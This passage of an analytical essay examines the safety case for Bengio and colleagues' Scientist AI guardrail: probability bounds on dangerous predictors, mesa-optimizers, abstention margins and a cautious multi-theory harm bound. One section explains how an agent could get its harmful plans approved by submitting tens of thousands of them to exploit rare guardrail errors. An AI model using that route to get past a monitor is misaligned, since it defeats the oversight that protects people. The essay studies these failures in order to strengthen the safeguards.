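R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks within any one band of loss values. It describes the networks that random starting weights could produce, before any training.

C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the fraction of dangerous networks within a band. If one in a million random networks in a band is dangerous, and one in 1,000 trained networks in the same band is dangerous, then C_bad is at least 1,000.

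Every trained network falls in some band. Within each band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall dangerous fraction is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is 10^−12 and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10^−9. If C_bad is instead 10^12, the bound is 1 and gives no information. The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite and that training never produces a network that was impossible at the start. The first condition is nearly automatic for a real network, which has a finite number of possible settings. The theorem is reassuring only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

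The bound also doesn't cover harm that the exact posterior underestimates, because that posterior determines what counts as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior dominated by a malicious agent would assign that agent's harms a high probability, so the guardrail would withhold the answer. This works if the hypothesis describes the agent's effects openly, but not for the inhabitants in Christiano's argument, who would write whatever bits made a harmful action look safe. The safety case therefore depends on a neutral prior and on data that nobody has selected to cause harm.

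### Many errors from one cause

According to the earlier argument, R_shell is small because harmful errors would have to fit together across many questions. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before those users suffered severe harm. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* likewise argues that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

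The theorem doesn't assume independent errors, and the paper presents the chatbot figure only as an illustration. But without something close to independence, there is little reason to expect numbers that small. For example, the guardrail might have learned to judge each message separately and so miss slow manipulation, in which case all 10,000 errors would have one cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had this fault, R_shell would be at least about 0.001.

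Trained networks have faults of this kind, such as the chess network's tendency to play safe. Neither that tendency nor the chatbot guardrail's fault involves a goal, but a predictor can be dangerous in the paper's sense without having a goal.

A more detailed version of the argument bounds the dangerous fraction by an expression that shrinks exponentially with the number of independent ways in which predictors in a band can differ. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this number is close to the number of possible questions, which is astronomically large. That seems too high for a neural network. A network with 10^11 weights can vary in at most 10^11 directions, however many questions one can ask it, and training makes many answers depend on the same weights. They warn that their estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the weights can change a lot with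 little effect on the loss.

A cruder estimate treats a dangerous predictor as a sound one with something added. If the addition takes k bits to specify, perhaps one in 2^k predictors in the band has it. A fraction of 10^−12 then corresponds to about 40 bits, or five bytes. That is not much for specifying a complete scheming agent, but it might be enough to redirect planning machinery the network already uses to predict people. This calculation is too rough to give a value for R_shell, but it suggests the value depends much more on what the network can reuse than on how many errors the harm requires.

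### Does C_bad assume what is in dispute?

Bengio and colleagues argue that if an optimizer were hidden in the predictor's weights, its aims would either show up in the explanations that people can audit or cause a coordinated pattern of errors on questions about harm. In the second case, the network counts as dangerous and the theorem applies to it.

The theorem applies whatever causes the errors, but including hidden optimizers in the count does not show that they are rare. The coordinated errors, described as high-loss behaviour, also need not have high loss, because errors on very rare questions hardly raise the average. R_shell could still be small, because it compares networks with the same loss.

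The main dispute is about C_bad, which measures how strongly training favours dangerous networks over equally accurate harmless ones. People who worry about mesa-optimizers think C_bad may be large, so assuming it is small largely means assuming they are wrong.

Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be small. Without feedback about consequences, training can respond only to features such as the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss. It would favour dangerous networks only if one of those features happened to correlate with danger. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor will learn to manipulate people because manipulation is rewarded. But the arguments from limited computation don't depend on such feedback. According to them, log loss alone favours compact procedures such as search.

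Suppose one in 1,000 low-loss networks runs an internal search, and these include all the dangerous ones. If gradient descent always ends at a searching network because such networks are easier to reach, the dangerous fraction rises by a factor of 1,000, even though no consequence has influenced training. With R_shell at 10^−12, the bound rises only to 10^−9. With R_shell at 10^−6, it rises to 10^−3, which is far too high for a system that monitors powerful agents. A preference for search is therefore harmless only if dangerous networks are extremely rare among those that search.

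Mingard and colleagues may have come closest to measuring C_bad when they found a rough match between trained classifiers and the posterior. The same match for dangerous functions in large predictors would be reassuring, but a million training runs on handwritten digits provide almost no evidence about functions with a frequency of 10^−12.

Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors in the loss bands where training ends up. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random starting weights almost never give a low loss, so researchers would need a method such as Langevin sampling to explore those bands. For large networks, such methods reach only the neighbourhood of a trained solution.

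The paper also gives a simpler argument that doesn't use C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and its guardrail becomes as safe as the posterior's. This resembles Cohen's view that a good enough approximation is about as safe as the exact calculation. The argument doesn't help with questions where a close approximation is infeasible.

### Abstaining when the computation runs out

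Appendix C.2 of the paper addresses the objection that exact inference is intractable. The accuracy results hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation. With finite data and computation, the proposal relies on safety margins and on abstaining when uncertainty is large. For example, if the exact probability of harm must stay below 1% and the predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the scaffold can release answers whose estimated probability of harm is below 0.6%.

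Setting this margin requires knowing how large the error can be. Dagum and Luby's theorem makes it unlikely that a useful margin can cover every possible question, so a useful margin has to rely on the questions that arise in practice being easier than the worst case.

A well-trained predictor's uncertainty may often reflect its own limits, as when it spreads its probability evenly over the possible factors of a 617-digit product. A network is dangerous when it is confident and wrong. Bengio and colleagues show that such cases become rare as training continues, if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face in use. Their guarantee is an average over those questions, so serious errors on unusual ones are still possible. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

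An agent trying to get past the guardrail would look for unusual questions. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans, with no pattern to its mistakes. An agent that can submit 50,000 different harmful plans has more than a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. The agent can therefore use the errors for its own goal, even though they serve no goal of the predictor's. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantee.

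Using the predictor to choose actions creates a similar problem. Bengio told Wiblin that one could turn it into an agent by asking how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The best-scoring action out of thousands tends to be one whose risk the predictor has underestimated. He believes a modified form of training can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the 2026 paper doesn't cover agents built this way.

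### A harm bound that uses the most cautious theory

Averaging the probability of harm across theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 98% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a posterior probability of 2% and gives it a 60% chance. The average is only 1.3%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) studies a guardrail that instead uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory whose posterior weight passes a small cut-off α. In this example, it would use 60%, provided the second theory passes the cut-off.

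This is safe if the true theory stays above the cut-off, which it probably does. Suppose the coin from the drawer is fair. Then 1 divided by the fair coin's posterior probability starts at 2. After one toss it is 2.6 if the coin lands heads and 1.4 if it lands tails, so its average is still 2. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 times its starting value. The fair coin's posterior probability therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 1/200.

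This guarantee matches the one for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator. With the values used there, the guardrail has at least a 99% probability of keeping the true theory throughout. As long as it does, the highest estimate of any action's probability of harm is at least the probability under the true theory. A treacherous theory therefore can't cause the guardrail to approve a harmful action, although it can cause it to block a harmless one by predicting disaster.

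The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the hypotheses and that the posterior is exact. If the posterior is approximate, the protection can fail without warning. In the earlier example about large molecules, the network's errors left quantum physics with a posterior probability of about 10^−8, although the exact posterior favoured it. With a cut-off of 10^−5, the guardrail would drop the correct theory, and the guardrail's highest estimate could then be too low. A generative flow network that had never proposed the theory would have the same problem.

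If every approximate weight were within a factor of 100 of the exact one, dividing the cut-off by 100 would restore the guarantee. But guaranteeing any such factor is intractable in general. A lower cut-off also admits additional strange theories, any one of which can block an action, so the guardrail would become less useful as its approximation got worse.

### Criticism and progress so far

*Safety from Honesty* leaves several other questions open. Its guarantee covers one predictor, not several that interact, and it depends on people choosing the right harm to guard against. The paper also doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Some of the predictor's internal information might not be expressible in words, so its explanations would leave that information out.

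*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier design posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system asked how to cure cancer could answer with steps that include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is meant to withhold such an answer, so the objection is strongest where the harm estimate is unreliable. The critique also argues that a system cannot learn causes from data without acting. That claim is too strong, because records of randomised trials contain evidence about causes even if the system didn't run the trials. But a system that can't choose its own experiments will probably learn more slowly than one that can, which matters if the two compete.

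Fornasiere and colleagues accept part of that drawback. If two theories explain the past equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and does not try to find out which is right. In March 2026, the team wrote that the work was under way and that they planned to test each component. In September, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that LawZero would spend part of the C$300 million on computing power. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, training a version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

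In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Testing them could show whether the predictor separates claims from facts and how often its guardrail fails, but it could not confirm that as few as 10^−12 of training runs produce a dangerous predictor. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10^12 independent training runs with no dangerous predictors.
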